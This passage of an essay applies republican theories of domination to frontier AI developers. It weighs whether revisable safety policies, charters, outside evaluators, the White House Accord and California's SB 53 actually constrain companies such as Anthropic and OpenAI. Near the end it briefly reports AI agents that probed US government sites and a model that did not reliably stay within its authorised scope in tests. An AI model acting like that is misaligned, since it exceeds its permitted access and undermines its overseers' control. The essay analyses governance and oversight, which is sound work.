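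This is a good reply to a developer that says the market leaves it no choice. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's decision to withhold its most capable model show that both companies had some choice despite competition. Vrousalis also argues that capitalists hold collective power over workers without any shared intention, and critics of competing developers need to show that these companies hold the same kind of power over the public. But the workers in his argument must sell their labour to someone in order to live. The public exposed to AI risk has no such dealings with AI companies, so his argument needs further work before it applies to them.

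### "Others would do it anyway"

The excuse that stopping would make no difference is partly a claim about how much risk would remain. Suppose that each of three developers runs an independent 1 in 100 risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97 per cent. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls by about a third, to 1 − 0.99², or about 1.99 per cent. It would stay the same only if the rivals' own risks rose enough to make up the difference as they took over the customers.

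Even if they did, and any one of them could cause the disaster alone, the excuse would only mean that they dominate the public too. The excuse is stronger when the harm requires several companies, because a careful company among other careful ones has no power to cause it alone. But such a company may still be a peripheral agent if its own haste helps make haste normal.

A more persuasive version is that the field would be worse off if its most careful company left, which might well justify staying. A man might buy a slave to keep him from a cruel neighbour, and if the law forbade freeing slaves, that might be the best thing he could do. He would still be the slave's master, and he should want the law changed. Likewise, a developer that cannot free the public by leaving the market can support a law that binds every developer, including itself. If it opposes such a law, it can't blame its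 rivals for all the danger.

Developers may also be able to do together what none can do alone. A holidaymaker who cannot reach the swimmer alone still has a reason to ask who will join the chain. Lovett and Pettit's conditions suggest that a developer should first say publicly on what terms it would slow down, and propose a way for rivals to check that everyone has slowed down. A clause that lets a company loosen its safety policy when rivals loosen theirs does the opposite, because it leads rivals to expect that if they rush, others will too. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, argues that people can change a structure by acting within it, since it does more than constrain them. If one developer published its test results in full, for example, investors might start asking the others for theirs.

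Responsibility extends beyond the developers. Gädeke warns that if we treat domination as the misconduct of a few people, we will think it enough to punish them and overlook everyone who sustains their position, which here includes investors, large customers and governments that decline to legislate. But Gädeke also cautions, in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, that people can reproduce domination while trying to end it. For example, an agreement among developers to slow down might make the public much safer, but it would also turn rivals into a team that could later agree to speed up again.

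## Whether a company can bind itself by a promise it may revise

A frontier developer cannot answer for its rivals, but it can limit its own conduct. It can publish a safety policy, write a purpose into its charter or promise to stop training if its tests turn out badly. Republicans have an argument that such limits leave the public dominated:

1. The company can expose the public to serious risk.
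2. Anyone who holds such a power over people dominates them, unless something outside the holder's own will controls it.
3. A limit that the company may revise is not a control of this kind.
4. So the company still dominates the public, however well it behaves.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A company that can revise its own policy might also face a strict regulator, who would control its power even if the policy did not. So the argument needs the further premise that no other check on the company is sufficient. Even with that premise, the argument doesn't imply that self-imposed limits are useless, since they may make everyone much safer while leaving them subject to the company's power.

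### The power and the need for control

Whether a company can expose the public to serious risk is a factual question, and the answer differs between companies. A start-up whose model can do no more than models anyone can already download adds little to the danger. Frontier developers cannot easily deny that they can create such a risk, because a company that publishes rules for handling catastrophically dangerous models presumably expects to be able to build one. Someone who thinks the danger is mostly marketing can reject this claim, but should then also see little value in the safety policies.

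The second premise is Pettit's, and Simpson calls it the Externally Controlled Will Requirement. Even a master's sincere belief that whipping is wrong doesn't meet it, and a company can change its mind in more ways than a master can. A person's conscience usually lasts for life, but a company can run short of money, fall behind a rival or replace its directors, and within a few years the people responsible for keeping a promise may not be the ones who sincerely made it.

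### Hobbes's sovereign

The idea that nobody can bind himself by a commitment he is free to undo is at least as old as Thomas Hobbes. In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law, because a ruler who can repeal a troublesome law was free of it all along: "he that can bind, can release". Hobbes thought every state needed someone whom the law could not bind, so he did not mean this as a complaint.

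If you promise to drive a neighbour to hospital on Friday, only she can release you from the promise. A company that makes the public a promise and reserves the right to revise it keeps a power that normally belongs to the person who receives the promise. If the company drops the promise after encouraging people to rely on it, they may fairly accuse it of bad faith, but it can answer that the promise always allowed for this.

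Hobbes's point applies to limits that the party under them can lift alone. It does not discredit every limit that someone can change, such as a statute that a legislature can repeal or a contract that the parties can agree to cancel.

A rule may bind its author for a while even if the author can revise it. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, discusses the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, who points out that laws must apply to the future and must not change constantly. The law may therefore conflict at any given moment with what the lawmaker wants. By the same reasoning, a company that must give ninety days' notice before changing its safety policy would be bound by the existing policy for those ninety days.

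Kramer objects that officials could always act together to take away anyone's opportunities, if necessary by killing her, so what she can do depends on their wills even when the laws are stable. He concludes that if dependence on other people's wills made us unfree, nobody living under a legal system would be free to do anything. Republicans would reply that officials who did this would face courts, voters and resistance. A company's ninety-day notice period needs similar backing, because if the directors can ignore it and release the model on day ten, it is only a statement of what they currently intend.

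In Pettit's example, Andrea binds herself by giving Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and telling him to return it only with a day's notice. This works because Bob has the key. If Andrea shouted at her neighbours when she drank, the arrangement would give them quieter evenings, but they couldn't tell Bob to keep the key, and he would have to return it if she gave a day's notice. A company that gives an outsider charge of its safety rules, on terms the company wrote, may leave the public in much the same position as Andrea's neighbours.

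### Ulysses and the English Crown

The social theorist Jon Elster took his best-known example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that binding yourself requires changing something in the outside world, so a firm decision is not enough. He also suggested that a society could bind itself by adopting a constitution.

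In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely withdrew that suggestion. People who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or a later generation. Ulysses also had a crew to keep him tied, but a society usually has nobody outside it to enforce the limits it sets on itself.

A company is better placed than a society to bind itself, because courts and governments outside it can enforce a limit on it. But they don't help if the company keeps control of the limit. A safety team that reports to the chief executive can hear her ask to be released, unlike Ulysses's crew, who had wax in their ears. Elster's doubt about who is doing the binding also applies to companies. Founders who write a purpose into a charter may mainly be restricting later managers and shareholders, which could be valuable but would leave the founders' own power largely unchanged.

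In 1989, the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast described how the English Crown became able to bind itself to repay its debts. Seventeenth-century kings often failed to repay loans on the agreed terms, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to many of his lenders. No one could make a king pay, so lenders were wary of lending to him. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown depended on Parliament for money, judges gained protection against dismissal by the king, and Parliament had shown that it could replace a king who defied it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, much of it to pay for a war with France, and interest rates later fell. Economic historians still dispute how much of this the constitutional changes explain.

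On North and Weingast's account, the Crown gained by losing the power to break its word. A frontier developer that means to keep its promises might also gain from an enforceable limit, because customers and governments would have more reason to trust it. But Parliament protected lenders because wealthy men sat in it and elected it. Most English people had no vote, although they helped to pay the interest through taxes on everyday goods such as beer. A developer's promises to its investors could likewise become completely reliable without giving the public exposed to its risks any power over the company.

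### Two companies with the same pledge

Ian Carter and Kramer would reject the argument's second premise. They think how free you are depends on how likely other people are to prevent you from doing things, so a power its holder will almost certainly never use takes away almost no freedom. On their view, if breaking a promise would hurt the company, the promise is worth something to the people it protects, because the company is less likely to break it even though it could.

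They can also explain much of what troubles republicans about slavery. A slave who stays safe by flattering her master can speak her mind or keep his favour, but probably not both, so she has fewer combinations of options than a free person. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, add that even a kind master may lose his temper, sell her or die. She would be virtually as free as anyone else only if all these things were extremely unlikely, a situation they call "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

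Suppose that Developers C and D have each pledged not to release any model that fails certain safety tests, and that each could drop its pledge without anyone's permission. There is a 2 per cent chance that C will do so this year and a 40 per cent chance that D will. Carter and Kramer would say that C's pledge does more for people's freedom than D's, but how much more depends on what we count as interference.

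If exposing people to the extra danger is itself interference, the chances of it are simply 2 and 40 per cent. If only an actual disaster counts, we also need to know how dangerous it would be to drop the pledge. Say that doing so carries a 1 in 100 chance of disaster that year. The chance that a company drops its pledge and causes a disaster is then:

- for C, 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000
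- for D, 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, or 1 in 250

A 1 in 250 chance of losing every option you have is serious, but on this reading even D would leave people almost entirely free. Critics of AI companies will find that hard to accept, but Carter and Kramer could reply that the danger is bad enough even if we don't call it a loss of freedom.

A one-year figure also makes C's pledge look more durable than it is. If the chance of C dropping it stays at 2 per cent every year, the pledge has about a 49 per cent chance (0.98³⁵) of surviving thirty-five years. D's pledge has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving two.

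### The doorkeeper

Pettit replies that you can depend completely on someone who is very unlikely to hurt you. In one of his examples, which Simpson recounts, the doors in front of you are all open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. You pass through only because he lets you, however likely he is to keep doing so.

Perhaps C is so unlikely to drop its pledge because its directors are sincere. Or perhaps they are no better than D's, but C has signed a contract that would cost it a billion dollars if it broke its word. Carter and Kramer would treat these cases alike as long as the chance of C dropping its pledge was 2 per cent in both. Pettit would give credit only for the contract, because other people enforce it and the directors can't escape it by changing their minds.

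Most of us would feel safer with the contract. This preference gives Pettit some support, but less than it seems to, because the probability view can explain it too. Sincere directors retire, so their 2 per cent is less likely to last. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer's advice that people who want to make the use of oppressive power unlikely should usually stop anyone from accumulating it. In practice, both sides have reason to want enforceable limits. They still disagree about the unlikely case of a company that was certain to remain trustworthy forever.

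Kramer illustrates the disagreement with a recluse who is strong enough to exploit everyone around him but firmly disinclined to do so. His neighbours don't have to adjust their lives to his wishes, and Kramer thinks it is a distortion to say he has severely curtailed their freedom. That seems right about the recluse, but the comparison doesn't fit a developer that builds a more powerful model every few months.

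Gerald Gaus gives a closer example, a former Soviet general who has secretly kept control of a nuclear missile. Gaus thought that the general made everyone less secure, but that it would be very odd to say he made everyone less free. It does sound odd to say that he dominates a farmer in Peru. But nobody who learned of the missile would be satisfied with the general's promise not to fire it. Whether we call the problem a lack of freedom or of security, the sensible response is to take the missile away from him.

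Republicans find it harder to account for degrees of unfreedom. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then C and D leave the public equally unfree, and D takes away no further freedom when it drops its pledge. According to Carter and Shnayderman, Pettit accepts that such judgements are implausible and denies that his theory implies them, but he can do so only by contradicting his claim that domination by itself makes people unfree. Pettit could say that D does a further wrong when it drops the pledge. He would still need to explain why it is better to live under C, and the obvious explanation is that C is less likely to hurt people.

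Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson reach a position like Carter's by asking when it is rational to be afraid. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes their example of homeowners who would like to paint their house white, although a city ordinance forbids it. The owners are unfree before a constable knocks on the door, but the mere possibility that one will come is not enough to justify fear. Goodin and Jackson conclude that freedom is the absence of *probable* obstacles. On their view, D's pledge gives people little protection, while C's gives them a good deal. But how much fear is rational depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe may be enough to justify a great deal of fear.

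Goldwater thinks Goodin and Jackson have misdescribed the house example. He thinks the ordinance interferes with the owners even before a constable arrives, just as a cell interferes with a prisoner who never touches the walls. If he is right, the probability that a constable will knock doesn't matter. It is harder to say that C already interferes with people, because the ordinance rules out white paint today, whereas C's freedom to drop its pledge has not yet prevented people from doing anything they could otherwise do.

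### Reputation as a check

When a company breaks a pledge, the main harm it suffers is often to its reputation. Republicans can count this as a check, since Pettit treats social norms as external restraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination suggests that the power that matters is roughly what someone can do without risking punishment by the state or by other members of their social group. A company whose customers would leave if it lowered its standards therefore has less power to lower them than one whose customers wouldn't care.

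How strong the check is depends partly on whether anyone finds out. A company that cared only about money would keep its pledge if

the gain from breaking it < the chance of discovery × the loss if discovered

Suppose a company could make an extra $2 billion by skipping some tests it had pledged to run, but would lose $5 billion in business if this were discovered. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the expected loss is $1.5 billion and the company skips the tests. If an outside auditor raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the company runs them. The auditor has given the company a financial reason to keep its pledge without having any power to stop it from skipping the tests.

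A company that may revise its pledge can easily avoid breaching it by announcing a new version before it acts. Journalists and campaigners may object, but updating a policy damages a company much less than admitting that it broke a promise.

Reputation also restrains a company through the people it needs. Customers can take their business elsewhere and researchers can resign, but either group may prefer a faster release to a safer one. Members of the public who are exposed to the risk can affect the company's reputation only by persuading others to care. Reputation also matters less to a company that doesn't expect to need it for long. If executives believe that their next model will put them permanently ahead, they may accept the loss of goodwill in the situation where the pledge would matter most.

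### Rules that hold and rules the public controls

Whether a self-imposed limit can end domination depends on what makes power arbitrary. On Lovett's account, a company's own published safety rules could be enough, as long as something reliably made the company follow them.

Lovett also accepts goals as constraints, so a company might offer its mission, but a goal such as benefiting humanity forbids very little that executives would want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the republican doubt that powerful people can reduce their domination of others by restraining themselves. So his account can credit a rule that a company imposes on itself, but only if the rule is effective when the company would rather ignore it.

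A rule that the company can change on a year's notice, and that a court enforces until the change takes effect, is a borderline case. People know what the company may do for the next twelve months and have that long to ask for a law. Lovett could reasonably say that the rule constrains the company for the year, but hardly that it protects anyone from what the company decides to do afterwards.

On Pettit's later account, even a permanent and perfectly enforced rule would not free the public from domination if the company wrote it and kept a good deal of power under it. Suppose the rule allows models with up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The public had no say in that limit, and the company may impose any risk up to it.

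A company that gives up a power, instead of promising not to use it, can no longer dominate anyone by holding it. If a developer destroyed its only copy of a dangerous model, even without being asked, and could not build another, it would no longer dominate the public through that model. So on Pettit's view, a limit that a company imposes on itself can reduce its domination of the public, provided the company cannot undo it.

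A safety limit that no one could change would leave people stuck with any mistakes in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Gwilym David Blunt, in which a legislator builds machines to enforce his rules for the benefit of one group, makes them impossible to reprogram, and dies. If this is domination, Blunt suggests, the system itself must be doing the dominating, since nobody is left who could change it. An unchangeable safety limit would be far less sinister, but the risk of permanent mistakes is still a reason to let someone, though not necessarily the company, revise the limit as the dangers change.

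### Five questions

These disputes suggest five questions to ask about any mission constraint, meaning a limit a company places on itself in the name of its stated purpose.

1. Who wrote it? As Elster noticed, people who say they are binding themselves are often binding someone else.
2. Who can change it? If the company can do so alone, it is in the position of Hobbes's sovereign.
3. Who can enforce it? The Crown's promises became credible to lenders once Parliament and the courts could hold it to them.
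4. What does a breach cost? Carter and Kramer would ask this first, because the cost affects how likely a breach is.
5. What can the exposed public do? For Pettit, a limit that other people control on the public's behalf is still not under the public's control.

The table gives typical answers for six kinds of limit, from an executive's private resolve to a statute. A company cannot impose a statute on itself, but the table includes one for comparison.

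| Limit | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | What the exposed public can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private resolve | The executives | The executives, at any time | Nobody | A bad conscience | Nothing, since they don't know about it |
| Published policy | The company | The company, by publishing a new version | Usually nobody outside the company | Some loss of reputation | Criticise it |
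| Policy with a notice period and an outside auditor | The company | The company, after the notice period | The auditor can report a breach but not stop it | A greater loss of reputation, since discovery is likelier | Criticise it, and campaign before a change takes effect |
| Contract with a customer | The company and the customer | The two of them together | The customer, in court | Damages and perhaps the customer's business | Usually nothing |
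| Charter clause | The founders or the board | Usually the directors and shareholders together | Usually the directors or shareholders | A lawsuit, or the directors' jobs | Usually no more than criticise it |
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature | Regulators, courts and sometimes members of the public | Fines, closure or prison | Vote, campaign and sometimes sue |

Limits lower in the table are not always stronger. A contract with a large customer may cost more to break than a charter clause, but the company and the customer can easily cancel it if it suits them both. A statute can also be weak if the industry's lawyers drafted it and the regulator has no staff.

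A company can put a great deal of effort into making its promises easier to enforce and harder to break, yet still leave the people at risk able only to criticise. It could give them more power without waiting for a statute, for instance by signing a contract that lets a panel of citizens, chosen by lot, veto any weakening of its safety rules and enforce the veto in court. The company would still have written the original rules, but it would need the consent of some of the people at risk to relax them.

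## Safety policies that companies write and rewrite

Safety frameworks are the easiest self-imposed limits to examine, because Anthropic and OpenAI both publish theirs and have rewritten them. The documents show who wrote each limit, who can change or enforce it, what consequences a breach has, and what the public put at risk can do.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths. The policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind. In the document that made this commitment, Anthropic also said the framework would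 "evolve over time", and so reserved the right to change the pledge.

Anthropic kept the pledge in its policy through version 2.2. It summed up its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic later said this commitment did not depend on what other developers did. But in a footnote to the policy, it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

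On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

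If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a capable competitor is careless, or if it can't tell whether the competitor is careless. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of these cases applies.

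Anthropic justified the change as an answer to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

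This is a good argument against promising to pause in all circumstances, because a pause by one company could leave the world in more danger, but it is a weaker argument for the policy that replaced Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic could have kept the pledge, with its exception for careless rivals, and asked someone outside the company to decide when the exception applied. Instead, it decides for itself and makes no promise in the conditions where outsiders would most need one.

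### Who approved the change and who heard about it

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help protect its mission. The officer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, oversees the policy and makes judgement calls about what it means. Anthropic need not tell the public about a change before the day it takes effect. It gave no earlier notice of version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, so people who wanted to campaign to keep the pledge heard about the change only once the pledge was gone.

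Enforcement is also largely internal. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe. The chief executive and the officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. They need the approval of the board and the Trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

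The change hurt Anthropic mostly by damaging its reputation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think such commitments by AI companies are worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep, but they worry that other developers will copy the weaker policy.

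Anthropic can reply, much as Hobbes's sovereign could, that it had kept the right to revise the policy all along.

### Revision as learning

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in under three years. The changelog in version 3.4 records both tighter and looser rules.

| Version | Date | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces safety levels |
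| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows longer between full rounds of testing and replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds for weapons and for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause and adds regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause in other cases |
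| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold and requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

The companies' best defence of these rewrites is that nobody knew in 2023 how to test for dangers that did not yet exist. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports problems from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. Testing every three months had taken time that staff could have spent improving the tests. A fixed list of tests could also miss a new danger, or keep a company testing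 for one that had turned out not to matter.

A rigid rule can be unsafe, and a developer that still followed its 2023 policy to the letter would probably be more dangerous as a result. Someone should therefore be able to revise the rules, but it need not be the developer. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic itself says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

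Anthropic also sets itself goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It grades its own progress and sometimes exceeds them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The work is useful, but more people would have reason to trust the grade if someone else had given it.

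### Moving a threshold

The threshold for AI research shows how much a rule's effect depends on who interprets it. In version 3.0, Anthropic said a model would cross the threshold if it could produce two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

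In July Anthropic considered a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools bring it back up. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That reading is sensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and crossing it creates obligations for Anthropic, such as getting an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model.

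On 5 November, METR, an outside organisation, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Unlike Anthropic, though, it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, filed five days later, in which the company said it had now met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, and the order of events doesn't show that METR changed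 Anthropic's mind. But under the policy, METR's judgement had no effect unless Anthropic came to share it.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

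OpenAI describes this last provision more cautiously. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase as a result.

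These conditions make the provision better than a simple escape clause, and the promise to announce any adjustment gives critics something to respond to. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. The clause also exposes the public to a risk that no single company controls. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its rivals too, so one reckless competitor could give both companies a reason to lower their standards.

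In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Later that month it said it would rewrite the framework again, but it then judged Astra under the existing version.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also held back in 2026 when it was expensive to do so. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August and then more widely in September. The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government sites. Later that month, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for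 several weeks.

In November Anthropic went further and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. He said Anthropic's wait might grow, and that a short one was enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

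These companies will sometimes give up money for safety, which is consistent with the republican critique. A kindly master's restraint makes his slave better off, but the master decides how long it lasts. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic will start in January unless it is dissatisfied with its own progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic would stop developing AI altogether if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which also leaves the public dependent on what Anthropic believes.

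The comparison with a master fits less well if outside pressure forced the companies to stop. OpenAI paused after its agents had got into other people's systems, when it had customers, lawsuits and legislators to worry about, and Pettit would count those as external checks. Amodei, by contrast, says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company "undertook it proactively". If so, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's character than of any limit on its power.

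Carter and Kramer would take the pauses more seriously, since the pauses make it less likely that either company will run a serious risk whenever it can. That seems right, although the evidence covers only delays of weeks or months. A company that paused for six weeks when it could catch up afterwards might not pause if it expected to lose its lead permanently.

Amodei presents voluntary restraint as temporary. He describes Anthropic's recent actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", and he proposes legislation that would impose similar duties on every frontier developer. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he accepts that developers should not be free to set their own pace.

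### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions.

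CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

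The main objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the evaluator METR takes no payment, though it accepts free use of the models. That makes METR hard to influence with money, but it gives the public no part in choosing the evaluator.

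METR's autumn work at Anthropic, which began before the September pledge and is separate from it, suggests what evaluators can achieve. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR spent about eleven weeks interviewing staff and analysing internal data that Anthropic supplied. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have established this from published material, and the finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

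Evaluators of this kind make a company's decisions less private in Anderson's sense, because someone outside the company can now find out how it makes them. Like the auditor, they also make it harder for the company to break a promise unnoticed. However, they can't stop a release, and Amodei describes the commitment as voluntary and unilateral. A company could presumably end the arrangement if it was willing to explain why.

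### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, make a board committee responsible for those controls, and work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

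The Accord improves on a company's own policy because no signatory can rewrite it alone. Several rivals also made the same commitments, so each has less reason to fear that caution will make it fall behind. This partly addresses the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause.

But a company that can't rewrite the Accord can still ignore it without breaking the law. It would face embarrassment and perhaps the anger of a president, who can do a company a great deal of damage. He can also overlook a breach, and members of the public have no right to complain to anyone if he does. Americans elected the president who signed the Accord, which gives them some indirect influence over it, but much less than they would have over a law that a court could enforce after he had lost interest.

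### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

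The Act mainly changes enforcement. Before it, a developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than criticism, but in California it can now be sued. The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards a dangerous model needs, so the company still writes the rules. The company can also still weaken them, provided it gives its reasons within thirty days of the change. Nobody has to accept those reasons, and they can come too late for anyone to prevent the change.

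SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not prevent the change. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day of the change, sooner than the thirty-day rule would have required. In any case, the company describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. One section covers how OpenAI updates and approves the document.

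Companies have good reasons to keep the documents apart. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, without having to cover every legal obligation. A company might also be less willing to set ambitious goals if missing one could lead to a lawsuit. But when the documents are separate, the state may be unable to enforce the promises people know best.

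*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms made by the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker compliance framework of this kind, and that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of models it has not released. If he is right, the gap is serious, because a model that speeds up AI research may have its most important effects before any customer sees it.

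Lovett could still regard SB 53 as real progress, because it moves developers closer to the position of the landlord who writes his own eviction rules but must answer to independent judges if he breaks them. Pettit would reply that the tenants still have no say in the rules. Even Lovett might hesitate, because developers can change their rules first and explain the change a month later. A developer that wanted to do better under the existing law could put its strictest voluntary promises into the framework that the state can enforce.

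## Charters, trusts and foundations meant to protect the mission

A frontier developer's board can approve a weaker safety policy at any time, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep investors from controlling that choice. Each has a public purpose in its charter and an unusual body with power over its board (a trust at Anthropic and a charitable foundation at OpenAI). These arrangements are harder to change than a published policy. They protect the companies' missions fairly well from investors, but much less from the people who run the companies.

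### What Delaware law requires

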